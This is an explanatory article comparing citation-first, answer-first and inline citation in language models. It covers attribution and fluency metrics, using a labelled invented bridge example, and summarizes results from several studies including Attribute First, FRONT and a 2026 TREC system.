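# Citation-first and answer-first generation: how the order of citing and writing affects attribution and fluency

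## What it means for a model to cite, and how citations and prose are scored

Citation-first and answer-first generation are two ways to get a language model to write text that cites sources. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. In citation-first generation, the model picks out the passages it will rely on and then writes from them. In answer-first generation, the model writes a text without references, and a second step looks for passages that support it. In a third method, inline citation, the model writes words and reference markers in a single pass.

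Language models sometimes produce false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and these read much like accurate ones. A model also has no knowledge of events after its training ends unless someone supplies it. Without sources, a reader must either trust the answer or redo the research.

The usual remedy is grounded generation, which means generating text that is supposed to rest on particular documents. Sometimes the user provides the documents, such as a report to summarize. When a search component finds them instead, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The developer first splits a collection of documents into passages. A program called a retriever then ranks the passages by how well they match the user's question, and the top few go into the model's prompt along with the question.

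Putting documents in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model bases its answer on them. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier findings that models with retrieval add information from outside the documents, ignore the documents, or contradict them. Standard retrieval systems also don't produce references, so developers have to add them, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers. Attribution is the link they add between a statement and the source text that is said to support it.

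### Three orders of work on one example

Suppose a user asks who designed the Tarn Bridge and when it opened. The bridge is invented, and so are the two passages that the retriever finds:

- Passage A: "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931. Building it took four years and cost the county twice the planned sum."
- Passage B: "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge. She later designed two dams in the north of the county."

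*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest template for the citation-first order. The model first receives the question and both passages and is asked only to copy out the relevant spans. Here it would return "opened to traffic in May 1931" from passage A and "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge" from passage B. Software then drops any span it cannot find in the passages, which removes invented quotations. Next the model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write. Both spans fit in one sentence, so there is one group. Finally, the model receives that group and any sentences it has already written, and writes "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in May 1931." The spans in the group become the citation, so nobody has to search for one. The surrounding text stays in the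 prompt during writing, with markers around the chosen spans, so a sentence can still include information from outside them.

In the answer-first order, the model may receive only the question. Writing from memory, it might produce: "Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in 1932." The simplest second step is to find the passage most similar to this sentence and cite it. If the retriever picks passage B, the wrong year stays in the text and now has a reference beside it. The system in *RARR* also checks and corrects the draft. A model turns the draft into search queries, such as "When did the Tarn Bridge open?", and a search engine returns web pages. The system keeps the best short snippet for each query, and a model checks whether the snippet and the draft imply the same answer. If they disagree, an editing step changes 1932 to 1931 and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The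 user gets the revised text with a report of at most five snippets. In the answer-first order, a model can also draft with the passages in view and add citations later.

With inline citation, the model receives the question, the labelled passages and an instruction to cite, usually with a worked example or two. It then writes, for example, "Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge (B). The bridge opened in May 1931 (A)." The model predicts each marker from all the preceding text, including the sentence it has just written. It can see the passages throughout, but it writes the words of each sentence before the citation, so the citation doesn't show whether passage B influenced the sentence or only matches it. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes corroborative attribution, where the source supports the statement, from contributive attribution, where the source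 affected what the model wrote. A citation is faithful if both hold, but the usual citation scores test only whether the source supports the statement.

Published labels for these methods are inconsistent. Schreieder and colleagues classify methods by when the system *retrieves* documents. Their "post-retrieval" class, which others call "pre-hoc", covers systems that fetch documents before writing, and it accounts for 58% of the 126 works in their survey that draw on external evidence. It includes both inline and citation-first systems, so a reader who takes "pre-hoc" to mean that the model chose its citations before writing will misread much of this literature. The other classes are "post-generation" (18%), where the search follows the draft, "in-context" (20%), where the user supplies the evidence, and "in-generation" (4%), where the model calls for searches as it writes.

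The term "generation-time citation" causes a similar confusion. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) uses it for inline citation, where a system writes text and markers in one step, and compares this with drafting first and citing second. The paper tests four methods of each kind, and by its description none has the model select evidence before drafting. Buchmann and Gurevych name attribution-first methods as a separate class but leave them out of their experiments because the extra model calls make them slow and complex. A result comparing "generation-time" with "post-hoc" citation therefore usually compares inline with answer-first generation, and doesn't show whether citation-first generation is better or worse.

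### How much text a citation covers

A citation links part of an answer to part of a source, and either part can be large or small. A citation for the opening date could point to the whole county history from which passage A comes, to passage A, to its first sentence, or to the six words "opened to traffic in May 1931". It could cover the entire answer, a single sentence, or only the date within a sentence that also names the designer. Slobodkin and colleagues call the level of detail in the source input granularity and the level of detail in the answer output granularity. Their system attaches citations to whole sentences and points them to spans of source text. They want these spans, which need not be continuous, to be as short as possible while still supporting everything in the sentence.

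Most work cites much larger units of source text than that. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cite documents and 40% cite paragraphs, while 12% cite sentences and 2% cite tokens. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) argues that document-level judgments are of no use to people, and its method checks each source sentence separately.

Granularity also affects support scores, which mean little without the length of the cited text. A long document is more likely than a short span to contain the statement that the answer needs, so a system that cites whole documents can score well more easily, but the reader then has to find the relevant line.

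### Scoring the citations

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Human raters first decide whether they can understand the statement in its context, and only then whether the source supports it. They judge the full meaning the statement has in that context. In a conversation about the release of George Harrison's first solo album, for example, they read "he was 25 years old" as a claim about Harrison's age when the album came out.

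Raters may make some inferences. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release supports the claim about his age, even though the number 25 appears nowhere in it. Harder cases depend on what the rater knows. One example in Rashkin and colleagues lists the running times of three films, and the rater must decide whether they support a total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. To do so, the rater has to add the times and know that these three films are the trilogy. The test doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so if passage A had misprinted the year, an answer that repeated the misprint would still pass.

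The original test gives a yes-or-no result. Gao, Dai and colleagues apply it to each sentence and average the results, so an AIS score of 0.8 means that four in five sentences are fully supported.

Human raters are slow and expensive, and most comparisons of citation methods now use an automatic substitute. The most influential is ALCE, short for Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It has 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets:

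- ASQA holds ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers. The sources are 21 million passages from Wikipedia.
- QAMPARI holds questions whose answer is a list, such as the films in which an actor appeared, with the same sources.
- ELI5 holds how and why questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with 899 million passages from the web as sources.

A system has to find passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each statement. A statement is a sentence or, in QAMPARI, a list item. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose 100-word passages so that people could check them easily and more would fit in a prompt.

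ALCE scores correctness, citation quality and fluency separately. For ASQA, correctness is the share of the known short answers that appear word for word in the output. For QAMPARI, it is precision and recall on the list, with full recall for any answer that has at least five correct items. For ELI5, a language model extracts three short claims from each human answer, and a classifier checks whether the output implies them.

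The three should be kept apart because a system can get a near-perfect citation score just by copying, while doing badly on fluency or correctness. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested a system that returns the top retrieved passage as its answer and cites that same passage. On ASQA it scored 99.4 out of 100 for citations but only 20.8 for fluency, against 66.6 for ChatGPT. Returning only the first two sentences of the passage fixed the low fluency score and still scored 98.7 for citations, but correctness fell to 18.9, against ChatGPT's 40.4.

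The citation measures depend on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. ALCE uses a classifier called TRUE, a language model with 11 billion parameters that its developers trained on datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis, otherwise 0. The definitions are then:

- *Citation recall* belongs to a statement. It is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The score of an answer is the average over its statements.
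- *Citation precision* belongs to a single citation. It is 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the statement by itself and the remaining citations entail the statement without it. The score of an answer is the average over its citations.

Suppose that an inline system answers the question about the bridge in three sentences, the last of which has no basis in either passage.

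| Statement | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge. | A, B | 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| The bridge opened in May 1931. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| It was the longest bridge in the county. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Passages A and B together entail the first statement, so its recall is 1. The citation of A is irrelevant, because A does not name the designer and B entails the statement without it. The second statement's citation supports it, so both score 1. The third statement has no support, so its recall and its citation's precision are both 0. Citation recall for the answer is 2/3, or 0.67. Two of the four citations count as precise, so citation precision is 0.50.

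The precision rule can mark citations as irrelevant when they support the same part of a sentence. Suppose a third passage, C, reports a ceremony for the bridge's opening in May 1931, and a system writes "Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in May 1931", citing A, B and C. The three passages together entail the sentence. Only B names the designer, so the rule counts it as relevant. But A and C both give the date, so removing either one leaves the sentence fully supported, and the rule marks both as irrelevant. Precision is therefore 1/3, even though every citation supports part of the sentence. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had human raters apply a rule that credits partial support when no single source covers the whole statement. All three citations would pass under that rule. Gao, Yen and colleagues knew of the problem but had no model that could reliably recognize partial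 support.

Gao, Yen and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the judgments of paid raters on answers from ASQA and ELI5. The two agreed on citation recall in 85.1% of cases and on citation precision in 77.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The automatic measures and the raters ranked three systems in the same order. The automatic score is less reliable for precision, where raters agreed with only 66.1% of the classifier's decisions to mark a citation as irrelevant. A system that often gives a second or third source will therefore lose points that a human reader would have granted.

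AutoAIS is the general name for this kind of automatic check, in which an entailment classifier replaces the human rater in AIS, but studies calculate it differently. Gao, Dai and colleagues find the single snippet that gives each sentence the highest probability of entailment, then average these probabilities. ALCE joins the cited passages before checking whether they entail the sentence. In the citation-first example, neither passage alone supports both halves of the sentence "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in May 1931". A classifier working properly would therefore give it a low score under the first formula and full marks under the second. This makes scores for text that combines sources hard to compare across studies. Slobodkin and colleagues report AutoAIS as the share of sentences that the TRUE classifier accepts.

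Other researchers avoid the classifier and start from a list of known correct sources. Saxena and colleagues define precision as the fraction of the system's citations that are correct, and recall as the fraction of the known correct citations that it found. They add "coverage", the proportion of known correct citations present in the response, which as worded is hard to distinguish from recall. The three-sentence answer in the table cites only A and B, and its precision and recall under ALCE were 0.50 and 0.67. If A and B are the correct sources for the bridge question, the answer as a whole scores 1 on both measures when compared with the list, and its invented claim about the longest bridge does not affect either score.

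Scoring citations against a list of correct sources avoids the errors of the classifier, whose accuracy can drop to about 50% in complex cases, according to work that Buchmann and Gurevych cite. They build their benchmark on known sources and count citation recall only for questions the model answered correctly, because no source can support a wrong answer.

The choice of definition can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same outputs with ALCE's measures and with a revised set. For gpt-3.5-turbo, precision is 39.54 under ALCE's measures and 72.33 under the revised ones. Among the seven models that worked from a few examples in the prompt and then refined their output, llama3-8b has the second-lowest precision by ALCE's definition and the highest by the revised one. ALCE's definitions are still used, and *Seeing Through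 the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that include more than text.

### Scoring the prose

Researchers also need to score the writing to find out whether a way of citing harms it. Most available scores compare the output with a reference text, usually an answer or summary that a person wrote for the same task.

ROUGE-L is the oldest of the metrics commonly used here. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. Papers often report their harmonic mean, which equals twice the length of the shared sequence divided by the combined length of both texts. Suppose the reference for the bridge question is the nine-word sentence "Ada Kessler designed the bridge, which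 opened in 1931".

| Answer | Words | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened in May 1931. | 13 | 9 | 0.82 |
| The Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Ada Kessler. | 12 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Ada Kessler designed the bridge, which opened in 1913. | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

The first answer contains all nine words of the reference in order, so its score is 18/22. The second is just as true and as easy to read, but it loses almost half the score because it starts with the bridge. The third scores highest even though it gives the wrong year. Gao, Yen and colleagues rejected ROUGE-L as a measure of correctness for ELI5 because it doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer and is easy to game.

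BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares words by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. BERTScore pairs each output token with the most similar reference token, and each reference token with the most similar output token, then averages the similarities to get precision, recall and a combined score. This handles paraphrase better than counting shared words. For the reference "people like foreign cars", scores based on shared words prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", an error BERTScore is meant to correct. Its raw values fall in a narrow range, so small gaps between systems are normal. Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, in which zero is the average score of random sentence pairs.

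Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained a language model, BLEURT, to do the scoring itself. They first trained it on about 6.5 million altered copies of Wikipedia sentences, which they made by swapping or dropping words or by translating a sentence into another language and back. They then trained it on pairs of sentences that people had rated, mostly from machine translation contests. Given a reference sentence and a new one, BLEURT predicts the rating a person would give, so it still measures how well the new sentence matches the reference.

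MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones, so it can't score a single answer. A language model turns each text into a vector, a clustering program sorts the vectors into groups, and MAUVE compares the share of machine texts in each group with the share of human texts. The score falls if the machine produces kinds of text that people rarely write, or if it fails to produce kinds that people do write. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two distributions are the same, and ALCE reports it multiplied by 100.

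| Measure | What it scores | What it compares that with | How it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | a statement | its source | human raters |
| AutoAIS, ALCE citation recall | a statement | its source passages | entailment classifier |
| ALCE citation precision | a citation | the statement and its other citations | entailment classifier |
| Precision and recall on known sources | a set of citations | a list of correct sources | matching |
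| ROUGE-L | an output | a reference text | shared words in order |
| BERTScore | an output | a reference text | similarity of token vectors |
| BLEURT | a sentence | a reference sentence | model trained on human ratings |
| MAUVE | a set of outputs | a set of human texts | shares of texts in clusters |

Papers report the last four under headings such as "quality" or "fluency". Each measures how closely the output resembles human-written text, so it reflects readability only to the extent that the human text is readable. In ALCE, the human texts for ELI5 are Reddit answers averaging 131 words. A system that replied in two precise, well-sourced sentences could lose points there because its answer didn't resemble a forum post. Gao, Yen and colleagues note that MAUVE is sensitive to length and style, and they treat it mainly as a sanity check that a system's scores are high enough.

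## The case for choosing sources before writing

A system that cites after writing must search for the passages that support each finished sentence, and these may lie in several documents. Slobodkin and colleagues call this a combinatorial problem because the system must first work out which snippets, out of all the source text, are relevant. A model that picks passages first and writes each sentence from them does not need this search, since those passages are the sentence's citation. The citation can also be short, because the model copied out only the words it needed. In the strict form of the method, every sentence has a source because the system starts each one from a passage.

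Selecting sources first may also improve the text itself. A prompt with several long documents contains much that is irrelevant to the question, and a model that has just copied out the relevant lines may be less likely to draw on the rest or rely on memory.

### Attribute First, then Generate

Slobodkin and colleagues built their method to summarize several news articles on one topic and to write paragraph-length answers to questions from supplied documents. The main version uses Google's Gemini Pro, as of December 2023, with instructions and one to four worked examples for each step.

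As in the Tarn Bridge example, the three steps are selecting spans h_1, …, h_m, grouping them, and writing a sentence from each group. For a summary, the model is prompted to select the most important content, about 200 words in total and never more than 900. For a question, it is prompted to select spans that answer the question, about 100 words in total and never more than 200.

Before the second step, software numbers the spans and cuts off each document after its last span. The model then sorts the numbers into ordered groups C_1, …, C_n. The summary prompt specifies at least seven groups, each with no more than five or six spans.

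In the third step the model writes one sentence per call. If s_{1:i} stands for the sentences it has already written, it looks for the next sentence that maximizes

p(s_{i+1} | s_{1:i}, C_{i+1}),

the probability of the sentence given everything written so far and the next group of spans. Suppose the model had put the two spans about the Tarn Bridge into separate groups. From the first it would write "The engineer Ada Kessler designed the Tarn Bridge." When it reaches the second group, it sees that sentence as well as the span "opened to traffic in May 1931", so it can write "It opened to traffic in May 1931" and need not introduce the bridge again.

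To find out whether the earlier sentences matter, Slobodkin and colleagues removed them from the prompt for 20 outputs per task. About 30% of the 113 sentences they examined were more cohesive when the model had seen the earlier text, mostly because they referred back to it properly. Without that text, an answer about the Ohio River gave the river's length, 981 miles, in both of its first two sentences.

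They also tried a shorter method, named after chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model selects spans as before, then in one more call groups them, drafts a sentence for each group and writes the final text. They also trained PRIMERA, a summarization model with only 447 million parameters, to carry out the three steps. A "joint" version selects and groups the spans in a single step.

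### What it gained and lost

The baselines were Gemini without citations, Gemini with ALCE's prompt for inline citation, and PRIMERA trained to do the whole task in a single step. The results date from 2024, the models are now old, and the test sets were small, with 65 sets of news articles and 45 questions.

| Summaries | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AutoAIS | Tokens cited per sentence | Sentences without citation |
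|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no citations | 19.0 | 86.1 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, inline citation | 20.3 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 843.6 | 3.4% |
| Attribute First, three steps | 16.7 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 0.0% |
| Attribute First, chain of thought | 19.5 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| PRIMERA, no citations | 19.9 | 85.8 | – | – | – |
| PRIMERA, three steps | 16.5 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 0.0% |
| PRIMERA, joint | 18.0 | 85.3 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 0.0% |

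| Answers to questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AutoAIS | Tokens cited per sentence | Sentences without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no citations | 33.1 | 89.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, inline citation | 35.2 | 89.9 | 49.8 | 2153.3 | 26.9% |
| Attribute First, three steps | 35.8 | 90.5 | 78.7 | 65.2 | 0.0% |
| Attribute First, chain of thought | 38.6 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 48.2 | 0.0% |
| PRIMERA, no citations | 32.2 | 88.8 | – | – | – |
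| PRIMERA, three steps | 24.7 | 88.0 | 52.7 | 20.9 | 0.0% |
| PRIMERA, joint | 27.0 | 88.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 0.0% |

On questions, the chain-of-thought variant beat both Gemini baselines on every measure, and its citations were about 45 times shorter than those of the inline system. The reference answers may have helped. They came from search engines that answer with citations, and Slobodkin and colleagues kept only those that human raters had found useful and fully supported. Such references probably favor a system that stays close to its sources.

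The results for summaries are less favourable. On ROUGE-L, the chain-of-thought variant did about as well as plain Gemini and slightly worse than inline citation. The classifier accepted 72.8% of its sentences, compared with 88.7% for inline citation. Part of that gap is due to length, because the inline system cited whole articles.

Other variants clearly lost quality. The three-step version scored 16.7 on ROUGE-L for summaries, against 19.0 for plain Gemini. Training PRIMERA to select first lowered its score by 3.4 points on summaries and 7.5 on answers. Many of the small model's spans were sentence fragments. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended the joint version's spans to full sentences, its AutoAIS on summaries rose from 48.9 to 83.9.

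Human raters compared only two of the systems, inline citation and the chain-of-thought variant. They scored fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Task | System | Fluency | Helpfulness | AIS | Seconds to check support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Inline citation | 4.7 | – | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summaries | Attribute First, chain of thought | 4.9 | – | 79.9 | 22 |
| Answers | Inline citation | 4.9 | 4.7 | 87.6 | 59 |
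| Answers | Attribute First, chain of thought | 4.9 | 4.5 | 94.4 | 35 |

The clearest gain is in checking time, which fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. Fluency didn't decline, but the raters never saw plain Gemini's text or the output of the three-step version, so their scores don't measure how the stricter procedure affects prose. Helpfulness fell from 4.7 to 4.5, which could be chance with so few questions.

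The raters found a 6.8-point advantage in support for answers, much smaller than the 39.5 points the classifier found. The raters probably scored only cited sentences, because the inline system left 26.9% of its sentences uncited and could hardly have scored 87.6 if those had counted as unsupported. The classifier may also have been less accurate on cited texts of more than 2,000 tokens. The human scores are limited too, because agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.37.

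The raters rejected one in five of the summary sentences that Attribute First produced. Slobodkin and colleagues looked at 109 rejected sentences and found that about 42% had partial support, with the missing detail often in the same source sentence as the cited span or in the next one. In one, the summary names Obama where the cited span has only "the president". A reader who opens the source at the cited span would usually find the missing detail.

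The paper also includes a small test of the answer-first order. Slobodkin and colleagues took texts written by plain Gemini and adapted RARR to find support for them in the supplied documents. AutoAIS was 67.8 for summaries and 50.2 for answers, below both Gemini versions of Attribute First. The citations were longer, at 138 tokens for summaries and 149 for answers, and 0.7% of summary sentences and 9.6% of answer sentences had none. The adaptation left out RARR's correction of errors in the draft, so this wasn't answer-first generation at its best.

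All these comparisons change more than one thing at a time. Attribute First, for example, differs from inline citation in both the order of work and the length of what it cites. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) isolated the order in an experiment on news summaries. Guan's system, CAMS, breaks each document into short claims, ties every claim to a word-for-word quote, merges equivalent claims from different documents and writes sentences from selected claims. A control version wrote from the same claims without citations, and a classifier added the citations afterwards.

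Citation precision was 84 with the sources fixed in advance and 79 with citations added later. More importantly, the control left 11% of its sentences uncited. Guan concludes that attributing first guarantees a source for every sentence, and that accuracy comes mainly from how the system represents and merges claims.

Guan also reran Attribute First as a baseline. Annotators took 14 seconds to check one of its claims, compared with 31 seconds for a system that cites whole documents and 9 seconds for CAMS. So Attribute First has also reduced checking time outside the original paper, but the reduction comes largely from short citations, which other methods could also provide.

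### Training a model to quote first

Prompting works only if the model follows the procedure in the prompt. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces FRONT, a framework that trains models to follow the procedure. It teaches Llama 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to write, in one output, a list of quotes with their document numbers and then an answer with citations.

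To get training examples, they took questions people had typed into Google, retrieved five passages for each and had ChatGPT write answers with citations. They threw out answers that were uninformative or poorly supported, which left about 8,000. ChatGPT then picked out the segments of the cited passages that supported each statement, and these became the quotes.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the quotes and the answer. This wasn't enough, because the model sometimes wrote suitable quotes and then an answer that didn't match them, so a reader who checked the quotes would be checking the wrong text. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the example text and doesn't directly penalize this mismatch. The model can ignore its quotes and write the answer from memory or from the full passages, which are still in the prompt.

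The second stage therefore uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Both outputs in a pair begin with the same correct quotes. The better one continues with the filtered ChatGPT answer. The worse one continues with an answer that a small model wrote from a few examples in its prompt, and which often doesn't fit the quotes. For each output, let r be the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model now and its probability before this stage. The loss for a pair is

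−log σ(β(r_better − r_worse)),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start both values of r are 0, so the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the mismatched answer to the matching one. The quotes contribute equally to both values of r and cancel out, so only the answers affect the loss.

Huang and colleagues tested the stages on ALCE. Citation F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of ALCE's citation precision and recall, and correctness is the measure ALCE defines for each dataset. The "plain" models were trained on the same answers, without the quotes.

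| Model | Citation F1: ASQA | Citation F1: ELI5 | Citation F1: QAMPARI | Correctness: ASQA | Correctness: ELI5 | MAUVE: ASQA | MAUVE: ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, inline citation | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 | 40.4 | 12.5 | 73.4 | 44.7 |
| 7B, plain | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 76.7 | 44.1 |
| 7B, quotes first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 7B, quotes and preference stage (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 | 40.8 | 9.2 | 81.9 | 36.9 |
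| 13B, plain | 68.8 | 45.6 | 23.7 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 84.4 | 46.3 |
| 13B, quotes first | 70.5 | 50.2 | 23.9 | 41.0 | 10.1 | – | – |
| 13B, quotes and preference stage (FRONT) | 76.0 | 59.8 | 25.1 | 41.5 | 9.3 | 76.1 | 34.4 |

Writing quotes first raised the citation score on every dataset, but preference training contributed more. For the 7B model on ELI5, quotes added 5.0 points and preference training added another 10.8. No model in the experiment had preference training without quotes, so some of the 10.8-point gain may come from learning to tell good answers from bad ones and have little to do with quoting.

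Correctness barely changed on ASQA and slipped on ELI5. On QAMPARI, recall fell from 12.9 to 11.5 for the 7B model, while precision stayed about level. The fluency results are harder to interpret. On ASQA, MAUVE rose for the 7B model and fell for the 13B model. On ELI5, it fell by 7 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 13B model, and ROUGE-L fell by 1.5 and 0.9 points. FRONT's ELI5 answers were also somewhat shorter, at about 75 words against 80 to 84. Length alone can affect MAUVE, so the drop needn't mean that the prose got worse. It is still a loss on the usual measure of fluency, and Huang and colleagues ran no human test that might have explained it.

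Another weakness of FRONT, which Attribute First avoids, is that the model writes its quotes freely and no software checks them against the passages. Human annotators judged 94% of the quotes genuine on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI. The rest were invented or carried the wrong document number.

### Collected passages, plans and quotes in the prompt

The idea of gathering evidence before answering predates both systems. WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) extracts passages while it browses the web, then writes an answer that refers to them. According to Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, WebGPT's developers used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train it to answer questions and supply the supporting snippets.

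In Fierro and colleagues' own system, a model with 3 billion parameters selects content by first writing a plan, which lists the questions its text will answer, sentence by sentence. In the "abstractive" version, the model writes these questions itself. In the "extractive" version, another model has already written questions that each passage can answer, and the first model copies some of them into its plan. Because each copied question comes from a known passage, the plan shows which passage each sentence should draw on.

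On 849 test questions, the version with copied questions reached a ROUGE-L of 73.0, compared with 63.7 without a plan and 63.5 with made-up questions. AutoAIS rose only a little, from 72.6 without a plan to 74.4 with copied questions. The difference was bigger for human raters, who judged 50 outputs per system and found 58.3% of sentences fully supported with copied questions, 49.4% with made-up ones and 46.9% without a plan. The version with copied questions took the fewest long phrases from its passages, so copying passage text doesn't explain its better scores.

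When Fierro and colleagues tested the abstractive version on ASQA and ELI5 without further training, raters judged 88.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 76.5% for ChatGPT with inline citation. But its answers contained less of what the questions asked for, with an average correctness of 17.3 across ALCE's three datasets, compared with 24.4 for ChatGPT.

One of their results goes against the simple argument for citation-first generation. The best versions of the system still wrote inline citations in the answer. When Fierro and colleagues instead took each sentence's citation from the passage behind its planned question, AutoAIS fell from 74.4 to 63.8. This is probably because the model can still draw on other passages as it writes, which makes the planned citation wrong.

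Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, have the model select sources as part of its reasoning, within a single call. Before answering, the model lists relevant spans, writes a sentence on how each passage bears on the question, or names the relevant passages. They tested GPT-4 on QuoteSum, a dataset of human-written answers that quote several sources, and averaged several citation scores. For answers that cite exact spans, listing spans first raised the average from 77.8 to 81.9. For answers with sentence-level citations, sentence-level reasoning raised it from 75.8 to 79.1. For answers that cite whole passages, all three kinds of reasoning lowered it slightly, from 68.3 to between 66.5 and 67.7. Choosing evidence first seems to help most when the citation has to be precise. However, a trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse at citing spans on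 the same dataset with any of the three kinds of reasoning.

The simplest way to choose sources before writing is to add one instruction to the prompt. *Reduce hallucinations*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, suggests asking for word-for-word quotes before the task when the documents exceed 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's *long context tips* gives the same advice and says that quoting helps the model ignore irrelevant text. The quotes are meant to improve accuracy and need not be shown to the reader as citations.

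### A claim-based system in 2026

Developers still build systems that choose sources before writing. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2026 track on retrieval-augmented generation gave teams 119 requests and a collection of about 553 million documents, and asked for cited answers of up to 1,024 words. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in the track that builds cited claims before it writes any sentence.

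The system takes the top 40 documents for a request, splits them into sentences and keeps up to 80 that overlap with the request. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, extracts short claims from these sentences and must cite the evidence for each claim. A cheaper model then looks for claims the first one missed. After removing near-duplicates, the system turns each remaining claim into a sentence of 12 to 28 words, which may cite up to three documents from that claim's evidence. Finally, a model checks each citation against its document and deletes those that don't support the sentence.

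By the team's own automatic scoring on development topics, the final check raised citation precision from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. The low starting precision means that many claims had a poor citation from the moment they were extracted. The check could only delete citations, and 1,948 of the 8,003 sentences in the submitted answers (24.3%) had none left, even though the system had started every sentence from a cited claim.

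The TREC system's writing suffered because it put sentences in the order in which it had selected them. Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions. Attribute First has a planning step to prevent this, and shows the model its earlier sentences. The TREC system had neither feature, so its choppy text is weak evidence about citation-first generation in general. Irankhah's team also tried extracting quotes before claims, but this did not improve results on their development criterion.

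### What selection misses, and what it costs

A model that writes only from selected passages can't include facts those passages lack. The TREC results suggest that many facts can be lost between retrieval and answer. On 25 requests, human assessors found that the team's retrieved documents covered 91% of the important facts, weighted by importance, while the answers covered 48%. The two figures come from different tasks with somewhat different inputs, and the word limit accounts for part of the loss, but retrieval clearly wasn't the main obstacle.

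Mody (2026) measured a related effect directly in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each of 944 ASQA questions, an embedding model, which compares texts by representing them as vectors, selected the most relevant source sentences. A separate 7-billion-parameter model then wrote a cited answer from those sentences alone. Mody varied how much text the embedding model kept.

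| Share of source text kept | 100% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known short answers found | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Citation precision | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

With the tightest selection, the answers lost more than half their correct content, while citation precision fell much less and followed no steady trend. A different selector, which kept only the best-ranked passages, raised citation precision from 0.51 to 0.69 as the share of known answers fell from 0.34 to 0.25, a change that would look like an improvement from the citation scores alone.

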